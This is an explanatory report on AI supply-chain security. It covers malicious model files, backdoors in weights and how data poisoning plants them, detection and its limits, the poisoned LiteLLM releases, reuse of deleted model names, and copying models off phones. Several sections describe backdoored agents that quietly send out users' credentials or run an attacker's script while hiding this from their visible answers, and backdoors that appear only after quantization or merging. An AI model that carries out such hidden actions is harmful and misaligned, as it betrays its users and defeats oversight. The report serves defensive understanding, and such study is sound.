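| PyTorch's restricted loader | Blocks | Rejects a model in 15.4% of repositories | 1,426 repositories |
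| PickleBall | Blocks | Rejects 20.2% | 252 models |

The rates for the two loaders aren't directly comparable, because one counts repositories and the other counts models, and the samples differ.

Small differences in the false-alarm rate matter because malicious models are rare. Suppose a company checks 100,000 pickle files and 12 are malicious, about the rate in the search of 760,000 models. PickleScan would wrongly flag around 25,000 files, and staff would soon start ignoring its warnings. DITTO would wrongly flag about 700, which staff could manage to check even with nearly 60 false alarms for every real one.

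The last alternative is to load the model on an **isolated machine** that has no API keys, no private data and no connection to the company's network. This doesn't restrict which code can run, so any harmless model that works normally can still load. Malicious code can run too, but there is little for it to steal. Isolation also works for Python files and scripts, which pickle scanners and restricted loaders don't examine.

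Some scanners load models in isolation and record what they do, but Pradhan and colleagues point out that this takes more computing power and can miss behaviour that doesn't occur during the test. A container also may not isolate a model well enough. The attacker behind the fake Qwen2 models later published a version with a script that could escape from a container and take over the host server, so a separate computer is safer than a container on an important machine.

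## Can a model be harmful when its files are clean?

A model whose files contain no malicious code may still have a backdoor in its weights that makes it give wrong answers whenever a chosen trigger appears. Loading the model on an isolated machine protects a company's keys from malicious code, but it doesn't protect people who act on the model's answers.

Suppose a carmaker downloads a model that recognises road signs. During training, a program showed the model a picture, compared its answer with the label and adjusted the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this millions of times. An attacker had added pictures of stop signs with a small yellow square on them to the training data, all labelled "speed limit". Every picture with the square had that label, so the model learned to rely on the square, just as it learned to rely on colours and shapes.

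The carmaker tests the model on 10,000 new pictures, and the model gets 9,900 right, or 99%. None of these pictures has a yellow square, so the backdoor doesn't affect the score. Even if 20 of them had one, 20 extra mistakes would lower the accuracy only to 98.8%. On the road, the model would misread every stop sign with a yellow square.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) warned that anyone who pays someone else to train a model, or starts from a downloaded one, may end up with a backdoored model. The paper's backdoored networks, including a classifier of handwritten digits, had state-of-the-art accuracy on the user's own data.

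Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes backdoors in weights from malicious code in model files. Malicious code runs on the computer that loads the file, while a backdoor changes the model's outputs. File scanners look for dangerous instructions, so they can't detect a backdoor in the weights, which are only numbers.

A model's outputs can still do direct damage if the model is an agent that uses tools. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that behaves normally until the system date is 2026, then adds a tool call that sends out the user's credentials. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), the agent added this call on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and never mentioned it in its visible answers.

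### Can a backdoor be impossible to detect?

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors cannot feasibly be detected. Their first method works with any model. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature hidden in the input, and only the attacker has the private key needed to create that signature. A tester who can query the model but not look inside it has practically no chance of finding an input that triggers the backdoor.

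Their second method provably hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. But the proof covers only certain algorithms that learn from random features (randomly chosen calculations on the input), and the attacker has to tamper with how those features are randomly chosen.

Both proofs use the standard cryptographic assumptions that certain problems are too hard for any realistic computer to solve. They don't show that all backdoors are undetectable, or that anyone can hide one this well in the weights of a large language model.

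Most research on backdoors in language models uses poisoned training data instead. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned examples can't get the same protection. If 1,000 labelled examples are enough to teach a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with 1,000 such examples can learn to recognise it by running the same training. In practice, the hard part for the defender is getting examples of the trigger before an attack.

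### How much poisoned data does an attacker need?

Developers train language models on text from the public web, where anyone can post. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. In models of every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 were not. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which is a huge amount for a large model.

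For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Adding more clean text evidently doesn't dilute this kind of poison, and a larger training set gives attackers more places to put it.

Gibberish is of little use to most attackers, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a more dangerous backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on that company's machines. It made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server.

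The largest model, with 4 billion weights, produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test requests. The rate was 51.9% for a model with 1.7 billion weights and 13.1% for one with 0.6 billion. It was only 10.5% for the largest model when the trigger was a rare string of characters. The models almost never produced the command without a trigger. Ordinary ability tests did not reveal the poisoning either, since the poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% and the clean one scored 58.3%.

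This attack poisoned 0.1% of the 100 billion training tokens, or 100 million tokens, which is over 200 times the 420,000 in the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used for the gibberish attack. But it still sometimes worked at 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the gibberish attack's total.

### How can clean data create a backdoor?

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that clean data can make data poisoning effective. They told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up a trait from another copy's outputs even when those outputs seem unrelated to it.

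A fresh copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, without the German instruction. The model trained on the mixture answered 72.0% of Michael's ordinary questions in German and none of anyone else's. Longer training on the poisoned lists alone had no effect, and training on 20 times as many of them produced German at most 4.0% of the time.

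Their explanation is that number lists and the name Michael always occur together in the poisoned data, so the data doesn't show which of them should trigger German. Training favours the smallest change that fits the data, which is to link German to the number lists, because they take up far more of the text than the name. Ordinary questions contain no number lists, so the German doesn't appear. The clean examples are number lists without German, so only the name can account for the German.

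Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for the share L of the trait that appears when the trigger is present:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger. If a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 with 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task (q = 1) raises L to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03. These constants were chosen for illustration, so the close match with 72.0% isn't evidence for the formula. But the formula correctly predicts that unrelated data doesn't help. The German disappeared when general instructions replaced the clean lists.

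The effect also occurred in an image classifier. Clarke and colleagues added a white patch to 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". The trained classifier read 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. When they added 9,000 normal, correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4, the share rose to 60.5%.

A company that tests a purchased dataset by training a model on it alone could therefore find nothing wrong, then create the backdoor by mixing in its own clean data. The evidence so far comes from two small language models and the digit classifier, all with poisoned data that the researchers made.

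### What happens when a company modifies a backdoored model?

Companies often fine-tune a downloaded model on their own data, which may weaken a backdoor but doesn't reliably remove it. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model reveal its standing instructions when the input meets a length condition. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model's accuracy on the new task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model without the backdoor. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes a backdoor that makes a model reveal a company's fine-tuning data. The model revealed more of the data as fine-tuning continued.

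Quantizing a model, or rounding its weights to save memory, can activate a hidden behaviour. If a format stores only multiples of 0.1, 0.249 becomes 0.2 and 0.251 becomes 0.3. An attacker can choose weights so that the model behaves normally before rounding and maliciously afterwards. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with several GGUF formats. In one test, insecure code was 88.7 percentage points more common after quantization.

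In *All-in-One*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) built models that turn malicious after any of several common changes. During training, they rewarded normal behaviour in the original model and malicious behaviour in copies whose weights they had disturbed to imitate those changes. The table gives results for three altered versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each with a different hidden behaviour.

| What the user did | Complied with unsafe requests | Inserted "McDonald" into answers | Answered in Chinese after a trigger |
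| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 6% | 1% | 0% |
| Quantized it to NF4, a 4-bit format | 76% | 97% | 95% |
| Quantized it to a 4-bit GGUF format | 11% | 92% | 78% |
| Merged it with a safe model | 98% | 100% | 94% |

Across four models and 13 kinds of change, the malicious behaviour appeared at least 20% of the time in 137 of 156 cases. Tests of the supplier's original model would miss this attack, so Zhan and colleagues advise testing a model in the form in which it will run.

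Merging combines the weights of two or more models. *Merge Hijacking* (2025) found that merging reduced an ordinary backdoor's success rate from 100% to zero, but a backdoor designed for merging still worked more than 90% of the time. A company therefore can't assume that merging with a clean model will weaken a backdoor.

### Do derived models inherit the problem?

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied 16,977 "vulnerable" models on Hugging Face, meaning that a scanner from the security company Protect AI had flagged the models' files. The scanner checks for unsafe loading, unsafe operations while the model runs, and architectural backdoors, which are malicious changes to a model's structure. It doesn't check for poisoned training data, so the study can't show how common backdoored weights are.

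Nguyen and colleagues show how widely people use models despite public warnings. They found 3,757 of the flagged models in code across 5,040 GitHub projects, and 657 in web applications on Hugging Face. These figures somewhat overstate the danger, because the most frequently mentioned model is a Hugging Face test file and scanners often flag harmless pickle files. A mention in code also doesn't prove that anyone ran the model.

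Developers had built 419 other models from 136 of the flagged ones, and the scanner had flagged 43 of the 419 too. More could have inherited problems. One popular flagged model had 24 derived versions, most of which nobody had scanned, and only four had moved to safetensors. Converting a model to safetensors removes the risk from pickle but copies the weights exactly, including any backdoor in them.

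### Has anyone found a backdoor in the wild?

The evidence on backdoored weights comes from laboratory studies in which researchers planted the backdoors themselves. None reports a backdoor that an attacker had planted in a model people were using. Nguyen and colleagues found no backdoor warnings among the 289 models whose use they examined most closely, but their scanner could detect only architectural backdoors.

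This is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, since the usual scanners don't look for them and the models pass normal tests. It would also be hard to prove that someone planted a backdoor on purpose, because models can learn similar flaws by accident. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, describes these as "natural" trojans. For example, a model that has only seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit this shortcut without tampering with the training data.

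### How well do the defences work?

**Trigger search** works backwards from the model to find an input that makes it misbehave. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in their programme's competitions, though it needs a lot of computing power. It is much harder with language models because a program can adjust a picture gradually but has to replace whole tokens in a text, and the person searching doesn't know what output the attacker chose. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that searching for the trigger and the output together tends to swing back and forth without settling on an answer.

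Microsoft's scanner avoids some of this because backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. The scanner gets a model to repeat fragments of its training data, then tests those fragments as possible triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with a fixed malicious output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 20%, which would make the scanner impractical for a whole model hub.

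The method also depends on the trigger appearing in the model's output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this with a backdoor triggered by an obsession with Harry Potter rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 samples from the model was related to the trigger, and that sample would not have activated the backdoor.

**Inspecting a model's weights** can also reveal a backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares the changes fine-tuning made to a model's weights with those in clean models. The method flagged every backdoor tested, but at first it also flagged two of six clean models that had learned in smaller steps. Correcting for the size of the changes removed these false alarms. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis works much better on small models than on large ones.

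Other researchers inspect activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes for each input. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that activations distinguish prompts with a trigger from those without one almost perfectly. But the researchers knew the trigger, and the features that detected it didn't necessarily control the response, so blocking those features might not stop the backdoor.

Retraining can reduce the threat from a backdoor, but Reese and colleagues say that removing one completely without harming the model's normal performance is an unsolved problem. Microsoft notes that several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors in earlier experiments by Anthropic.

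**Limiting what the model may do** can work without finding the backdoor. The defences in *SilentCall* inspect each tool call, so they can catch one that sends out credentials even though the trigger is just the date. Filtering the input wouldn't help, since every request in 2026 contains the trigger. Least privilege also helps, because an agent can't send out credentials it can't read.

This works less well when the harmful output looks like a normal answer. The road-sign model makes no tool calls, and "speed limit" is one of the answers it is supposed to give. To catch the mistake, the carmaker would need a second source, such as a map of stop signs.

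## What happens when a model supplier is compromised or withdrawn?

Testing a downloaded model for backdoors only covers the copy that was tested. The company still depends on suppliers whenever it downloads the model again, updates the software around it or sends a request to a hosted model. Attackers who compromise one of these suppliers can deliver malware through a source the company has good reason to trust, and a supplier that withdraws its product may leave the company without a model to run.

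A company's support chatbot might use a small downloaded model to sort questions and a large hosted model to answer them. The small model comes from someone else's account on a model hub. Python packages load it, and each package brings in others that the company may never have heard of. A router, either the company's own gateway or an outside service, sends requests to the large model. The large model's provider keeps the weights, so the chatbot works only while the provider is willing and allowed to serve the model.

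### Deleted names that anyone could register

On Hugging Face, a program requests a model by the name of the author's account followed by the name of the model. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) found that after an organisation deleted its account, anyone could register the account name. Saraf and Balassiano work for Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

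In a fictional example, a company called DentalAI has a model, toothfAIry, that finds cavities in dental images. DentalAI deletes its account, and every program that loads DentalAI/toothfAIry stops with an error. An attacker then registers the name DentalAI and uploads a malicious model called toothfAIry. The programs start working again, but with the attacker's model.

In that case users at least see an error. They get no warning if another company has bought DentalAI and taken over its models before the account disappears. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so programs keep working and nobody has a reason to update them. But a newly registered account takes priority over the redirect, so once an attacker registers the old name, the same programs receive the attacker's model without any interruption.

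The cloud platforms Google Vertex AI and Microsoft Azure AI Foundry let customers deploy Hugging Face models in a few steps. Saraf and Balassiano found that both catalogues still offered models whose authors had deleted their accounts. For each platform, they registered an abandoned name, uploaded a model containing a reverse shell and deployed it, which gave them access to the environment that served the model. On Vertex AI, this was a container with limited reach. On Azure, they gained the permissions of the customer's endpoint, which an attacker could use as a first foothold. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names anyone could register.

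The researchers deployed these models themselves, so their tests show that the attack works but not that criminals have used it. They reported it to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans for orphaned models every day and blocks their deployment. This protects Vertex AI customers, but not programs that download models directly from Hugging Face. In September 2025, Saraf and Balassiano wrote that the underlying problem remained.

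### How did a security scanner lead to poisoned LiteLLM packages?

Developers usually install LiteLLM, the gateway software, from PyPI, the public library of Python packages. In March 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP published two malicious versions there.

The group got in through Trivy, a tool from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. LiteLLM ran it to make its releases safer. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) explains that LiteLLM's build system installed Trivy automatically and so picked up a compromised version. This exposed the token that LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI. The attackers then uploaded their own packages without changing LiteLLM's source code or going through its release process.

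LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords, keys for logging in to other machines, and environment variables, where operators often keep API keys. The malware encrypted this data and sent it to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own.

LiteLLM says the malicious versions were online for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's time fits the number of downloads much better. Users and automated systems install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, so all versions together would have only about 68,000 downloads in 40 minutes, but about 258,000 in 152 minutes. The malicious versions would make up 46% of that larger total. PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installations took the newest version available.

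Many of these downloads came from automated systems that install the same package repeatedly, so there were far fewer victims than downloads. The security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack exposed 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 build pipelines (automated systems that test and package software). SC Media notes that these figures are reconstructions and need independent verification. *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026) reports a total of more than 1,000 compromised organisations across the group's attacks, so CloudSEK's 2,500 probably includes many that lost nothing.

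Krebs (2026), in *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*, quotes the journalist Andy Greenberg's description of how TeamPCP uses each theft to prepare the next. The group poisons a tool that programmers use and steals credentials from those who install it. Some of these programmers write tools themselves, and the group uses their credentials to poison those tools too. On 26 August, Australian police charged two men with 14 offences in total. Police allege that both were "principal participants" and received cryptocurrency for their work (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*).

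### The second poisoned release

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process. In *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, Dholakia describes separate repositories for testing and releasing, signed Docker images, and Trusted Publishing. With Trusted Publishing, PyPI accepts a short-lived token from an approved release process instead of a permanent one that attackers can steal and keep using. An unidentified attacker still got malware through this process on 21 October.

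*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when a settings file in a public repository exposed the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. LiteLLM's staff soon noticed, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key. The attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days after it was exposed.

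The agent tool needed a GitHub token to propose code changes. Its operators had given it an unrestricted token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The attacker took this token and gained control of every repository. Two-factor login didn't help, because GitHub treats such a token as having already passed that check. The attacker then also stole the tokens of two engineers.

The attacker then made LiteLLM's release system fetch its code from a different repository, whose name differed from the real one's by a hyphen. This change needed an approval that the attacker couldn't get, so they used the owner's token to switch off that requirement. A release also normally needs approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule that week to publish fixes more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker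 started it with one stolen token and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the office device rule even if LiteLLM hadn't relaxed it.

LiteLLM's own pipeline then built, signed and published version 1.107.0. The malware ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even for programs that never used LiteLLM. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the malware also took provider keys from the gateway's database and checked every hour for a server from which to fetch more code.

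| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First weakness | Compromised build tool | Leaked key that nobody cancelled |
| How the malware reached PyPI | Direct upload with a stolen token | LiteLLM's own release pipeline |
| Time on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | About 1 hour 43 minutes |
| Downloads | More than 119,000 | About 49,000 |
| Source code on GitHub | Clean | Clean |
| Official public Docker images | Clean | Infected |

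Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models each account could use. This is typical of LLMjacking. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October, though companies have little reason to announce one.

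### What can a router do with the requests it carries?

Instead of running a gateway, some companies pay an outside service, called a router, that offers many providers' models through one interface. Like a gateway, the router has to read each request to pass it on, so encrypting the connections on either side doesn't hide the text from it. It can also change any answer, and the customer usually has no way to check what the model wrote.

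Altered answers are most dangerous when an agent acts on them. Suppose a programmer's agent is waiting for a model's instruction to install a well-known package, and the router replaces the package's name with that of a malicious one. The agent installs it, and the programmer's records show an ordinary instruction from a trusted model. Researchers who studied third-party routers in 2026 found some that altered answers or stole credentials. Anthropic has alleged that Moonshot created a similar problem by secretly passing customers' requests to Claude, so that the customers didn't know who was answering them or who else could read their data.

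A bug in a non-malicious router can also cost its users money. In July 2026, an error in LiteLLM stopped Anthropic's prompt caching from working properly for some customers who used Claude through Amazon. Caching lets a provider reuse its work on text it has already processed, and charge less for it. LiteLLM reports that the share of requests that benefited from caching fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and that daily spending doubled or tripled for the teams that reported the problem. The answers were still correct, so the problem showed only in the cache statistics and the bill.

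A company that runs its own gateway doesn't rely on an outside router, but it still depends on the gateway's packages. For sensitive work, it can connect directly to the provider. It can also restrict which packages an agent may install, which protects it whether a bad instruction came from a router, a poisoned document or the model.

### When a hosted model disappears

On 12 June 2026, a US export-control order forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July, as the legal publication Lawfare recounted in October. There had been no security breach, and scanners or signatures could not have helped because customers had never had the weights.

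Customers could move to one of Anthropic's less advanced models, switch to another provider, or run a model with downloadable weights on their own machines. A gateway lets them make either of the first two changes by editing a model's name in their settings. A program that worked well with the old model may still fail with the new one, because models differ in how they follow instructions, format their answers and call tools.

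Even the same model may not work the same way through a different supplier. In February 2026, requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, failed for about three hours when the LiteLLM gateway sent them to Claude on other companies' clouds, because those clouds rejected settings that Anthropic accepts. Conversations can also be hard to move. LiteLLM found that OpenAI ties encrypted parts of a conversation to the organisation that created them. When the gateway sent a follow-up request through another organisation's account, the request failed, although new conversations worked. Switching to a fallback may therefore mean restarting long tasks.

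Suppose the support chatbot saves its owner $3,000 a day in staff time, so losing it for 19 days would cost $57,000. Preparing a backup model might cost $20,000 in engineering work, plus $1,000 a month for testing, which comes to $32,000 in the first year and $12,000 a year after that. The backup would be worth its cost only if the chance of such an outage were above 56% in the first year, or above 21% in later years. If one of the provider's older models could handle most of the chatbot's work, so that the outage cost only $500 a day, the total loss would be $9,500, which is less than the $12,000 a year spent on testing the backup.

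Most companies can probably manage with a cheaper exit plan than a backup model that is always ready. They can keep their prompts, test questions and training data outside the provider's systems, and try them on another model once or twice a year. The training data matter most if the company has paid to fine-tune a hosted model, because the provider keeps the weights and the company would have to repeat the training elsewhere. A hospital or an emergency service has more reason to pay for the backup.

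### Pinning, waiting and private copies

Pinning means asking for one exact version of a file instead of whatever version its name currently points to. On Hugging Face, a developer can pin a model by giving the hash that identifies a commit, which is a saved state of the model's folder. If an attacker registers DentalAI's old name, the program stops instead of loading a malicious model, because the new folder won't contain that commit unless the attacker uploads the original files. Pins would also help after a break-in at the hub, such as the one at Hugging Face in July 2026, because a customer who had recorded hashes beforehand could check whether its models had changed.

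Names such as "latest" don't give this protection. In October, several of LiteLLM's Docker tags, including `latest` and `main-stable`, pointed to infected images for over two and a half hours. A company that requested an image by its hash would still have received the old one. For Python packages, PyPI recommends lock files, which record the exact version and hash of every package an application uses. The common command `pip freeze` records only versions, so its output isn't a secure lock file.

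A matching hash proves only that the file is the one the company chose earlier, not that it is safe. Someone who pinned LiteLLM 1.107.0 on the morning of 21 October would have kept reinstalling the malware until PyPI removed it.

A waiting period reduces this risk. PyPI suggests setting installation tools to ignore any package less than three days old. This rule would have blocked both malicious LiteLLM releases, which were gone from PyPI within three hours. Security researchers could still discover malware if everyone waited, because they regularly scan new packages on PyPI, although 13 user reports did speed up the response in March.

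The greater problem is that attackers also exploit old versions. They began trying to exploit LiteLLM's login flaw 36 hours after GitHub listed it, so a strict three-day wait would have left a gateway exposed for another 36 hours. Dependabot and Renovate, which update packages automatically, therefore skip the waiting period for security fixes by default.

Excessive caution can also leave ordinary errors in place. At FutureSearch, the company whose engineer was first to flag the malicious release in March, staff began staying a release or two behind on LiteLLM. They later deployed an old version with an error that affected their billing, although LiteLLM's developers had fixed it three weeks earlier.

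For important systems, Saraf and Balassiano recommend scanning a model and then keeping a private copy. If the model's author deletes their account, a program pinned to one version of the model stops working, while a company with its own copy can carry on. Storage isn't a serious obstacle, since a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 GB, and ten versions would fit on a 2 TB disk. However, a private copy preserves any backdoor in the original, and a mirror that updates automatically will copy malicious versions too.

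### What does a signature on a model prove?

A model usually consists of several files, so the supplier's program lists each file's hash and signs the list. If an attacker has changed a single weight or replaced the chat template, the user's check fails.

An attacker can also sign a malicious model with their own key, so the user needs to know whose key it is. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, issues a certificate that links a key to the signer's identity for a few minutes. A person proves their identity by logging in with an existing account, while a release pipeline identifies itself automatically. The user then checks that the expected account or pipeline made the signature. Nobody has to store a signing key for years, so attackers have one less thing to steal. LiteLLM switched to this method on 15 November, after the second attack.

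Sigstore also records signatures in a public log that people can add to but can't secretly edit. If a thief signs a file in a supplier's name, the supplier can find the entry. This works only if someone regularly compares the log with the releases the supplier meant to make.

LiteLLM's two incidents show how far signatures and records of origin can help users detect a compromised package. In March, the attackers bypassed the release pipeline. If LiteLLM had already been using Trusted Publishing, the attackers' packages would have lacked the usual record of origin, and PyPI notes that users could have noticed this. In October, as Cornelißen explains, both the signature and the recorded origin looked correct because the real pipeline had produced them. Sigstore's short-lived certificates wouldn't have changed this, since the attacker didn't need to steal the signing key.

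Users could have caught the October malware by comparing the package with the source code on GitHub, where version 1.107.0 was clean. After the March attack, LiteLLM checked 20 earlier PyPI releases this way. No equivalent check exists for most models. Anyone can read source code and build a package from it, but few people have a supplier's training data or could afford to repeat the training, and even then the result might differ slightly. Even a correctly signed model may therefore contain a backdoor, and the supplier may not know about it if it came from poisoned data.

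Few users seem to check where their models come from. Nguyen and colleagues looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files from 817 projects, all of which used models flagged by a scanner. None of the patterns included verifying a model's origin. The study probably makes developers look more careless than they are, because people who check their models are less likely to use flagged ones, and a company may do its checks before the code runs. Still, NVIDIA's signatures on its models protect only customers who verify them.

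### Would a list of ingredients have helped?

A bill of materials is a list of the components in a product, with their versions and ideally their hashes. For an AI product, it should include the software packages, the models and what those models were derived from. It can make the response to an attack much faster, though it doesn't stop the attack. On 21 October, a company with an up-to-date list for each system could have searched for LiteLLM 1.107.0 and known within minutes which machines to isolate.

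Many companies need such a list because they don't know that they use LiteLLM. Some people at risk in March had never installed it themselves but had received it with an AI agent framework or another tool that depended on it. LiteLLM had to publish scripts that searched companies' build records for the malicious versions.

A supplier's list of components is its own statement and may be incomplete or out of date, and a correctly listed component can still be malicious. Most lists also leave out the tools used to build a product. A list of LiteLLM's components would probably not have included Trivy, because Trivy scanned the software but wasn't part of it.

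The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers of software and connected devices to draw up a bill of materials from 11 December 2027. The list must cover at least the top-level dependencies, meaning the components the manufacturer chose directly. A manufacturer could meet this minimum by naming its agent framework without mentioning that the framework installs LiteLLM.

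## How are models copied off phones and other edge devices?

A company that puts its own model on phones or cameras risks having customers copy it, because the device needs a usable copy of the model and the customer controls the device. Customers can't copy a model this way if it runs on the company's server, since they receive only the model's answers.

Attackers can also choose the most convenient device. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on phone models (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), points out that copying a model is practical for attackers on their own phone, but much harder on somebody else's while it is in use. On their own phone, they can install the app, change the system software and take as long as they like. Customers normally all get the same model, so one copy is enough.

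The software methods need at most profile A2, control of the device's software. Measuring the hardware takes A3 or A4 access.

### Taking the model file out of an app

An Android app is a package of files that anyone can download and unpack on an ordinary computer, so this method doesn't require A2 access. Many model files have recognisable endings, such as .tflite for Google's LiteRT format. Even if the developer has used an unusual name, the package probably contains a model if the app's libraries include words like "CNN" or "LSTM" (two types of neural network).

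Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, searched 46,753 apps from one American and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran models on the phone. To see which models were encrypted, they measured each file's entropy, or how random its contents look, on a scale from 0 to 8. Encrypted files score almost 8, while unencrypted model files usually score between 3.5 and 7.5. In 602 of the 1,468 apps (41%), the developers had not encrypted their models.

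Encryption rates differed widely between stores. Only 26% of the apps with models on Google Play encrypted them, compared with 66% on the Chinese store 360 Mobile Assistant. The 41% average is much higher than Google Play's rate because Chinese stores supplied 1,290 of the 1,468 apps.

Later figures are no better. For *SoK*, a survey that also retested published attacks, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) collected about 210,000 Android packages dating from 2020 onwards. They found 16,500 models in them and could extract 48.81% without decryption. Many apps contained the same models, however. When each model was counted once, about 3,000 remained, of which 33.83% were unprotected.

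The models found in many apps were evidently protected less often than the rest, probably in part because some of them were free. Huang and colleagues describe attacks that rely on app developers often reusing public models, which nobody needs to steal. Neither percentage therefore measures how much valuable work is exposed.

Some developers compile the model into the app's code, so there is no separate model file to find. This makes copying harder but doesn't prevent it. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe REDLC, a tool that uses machine learning to turn compiled programs back into models that can be trained further. It recovered 18 common models with 99% accuracy.

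### Reading a decrypted model from memory

Encrypting the model file stops people from getting the weights by unpacking the app, but an attacker with A2 access can insert code into the running app and copy the decrypted weights from memory.

Sun and colleagues built a simple tool that copies decrypted models from an app's memory. It examines each large block of memory just before the app releases it, when the app has finished loading and decrypting the model. It recognises models by words such as "conv1", a common name for a layer, or by looking for a block exactly as large as the encrypted file. One lending app encrypted its models individually, packed them together and encrypted the package again. The tool still copied them, because the app had to decrypt them fully before running them.

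The researchers tried the tool on 82 apps, got the AI feature to run in 29 of them and extracted models from 18. That is 62% of the 29 (their paper gives 66%) and 22% of the 82. Many of the obstacles were unrelated to encryption. Some banking and lending apps, for example, required a local phone number or bank account before checking a face or identity card, which would not stop a thief who lived in the right country. The extractions also affected more than those 18 apps, because 347 apps used the same models with the same protection.

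When Nayan and colleagues tried the tool on ten randomly chosen encrypted models, they got no complete, usable copies. Some apps resisted the inserted code, others required an account, and the tool had trouble finding where a model began and ended in memory. It also recognises only certain formats, and developers keep adopting new ones. The test was small, and its results are better evidence of the tool's age than of whether the weights are in memory. But Nayan and colleagues are probably right that the method suits a thief who wants one company's model much better than a thief who wants thousands of models.

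A thief who has a model's weights may still be unable to use them, because the model may be in a private format or the thief may not know what input it takes. Huang and colleagues therefore distinguish between reaching a model and recovering a complete, reusable one. But over 81% of the apps Sun and colleagues examined contained models that would run directly in common software. The developer of one malware detector had left its model unencrypted but encrypted the list of more than a thousand features that the model takes as input. The researchers recovered that list from the running app too.

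### Using the app's own code to run its model

An attacker who can't read a model's format can leave the model in the app and make the app run it. *DeMistify* (Ren, Zuo et al., 2024) automates this approach.

Suppose a bank's app recognises its customers' faces. The app's ordinary code passes a photo to a library, which runs the model and returns a result. DeMistify starts from the few points where code can call the library and traces backwards to find the smallest set of functions that face recognition needs. It then calls those functions in the right order with the attacker's photos. The app checks its own valid licence and decrypts the model, as it would for a customer.

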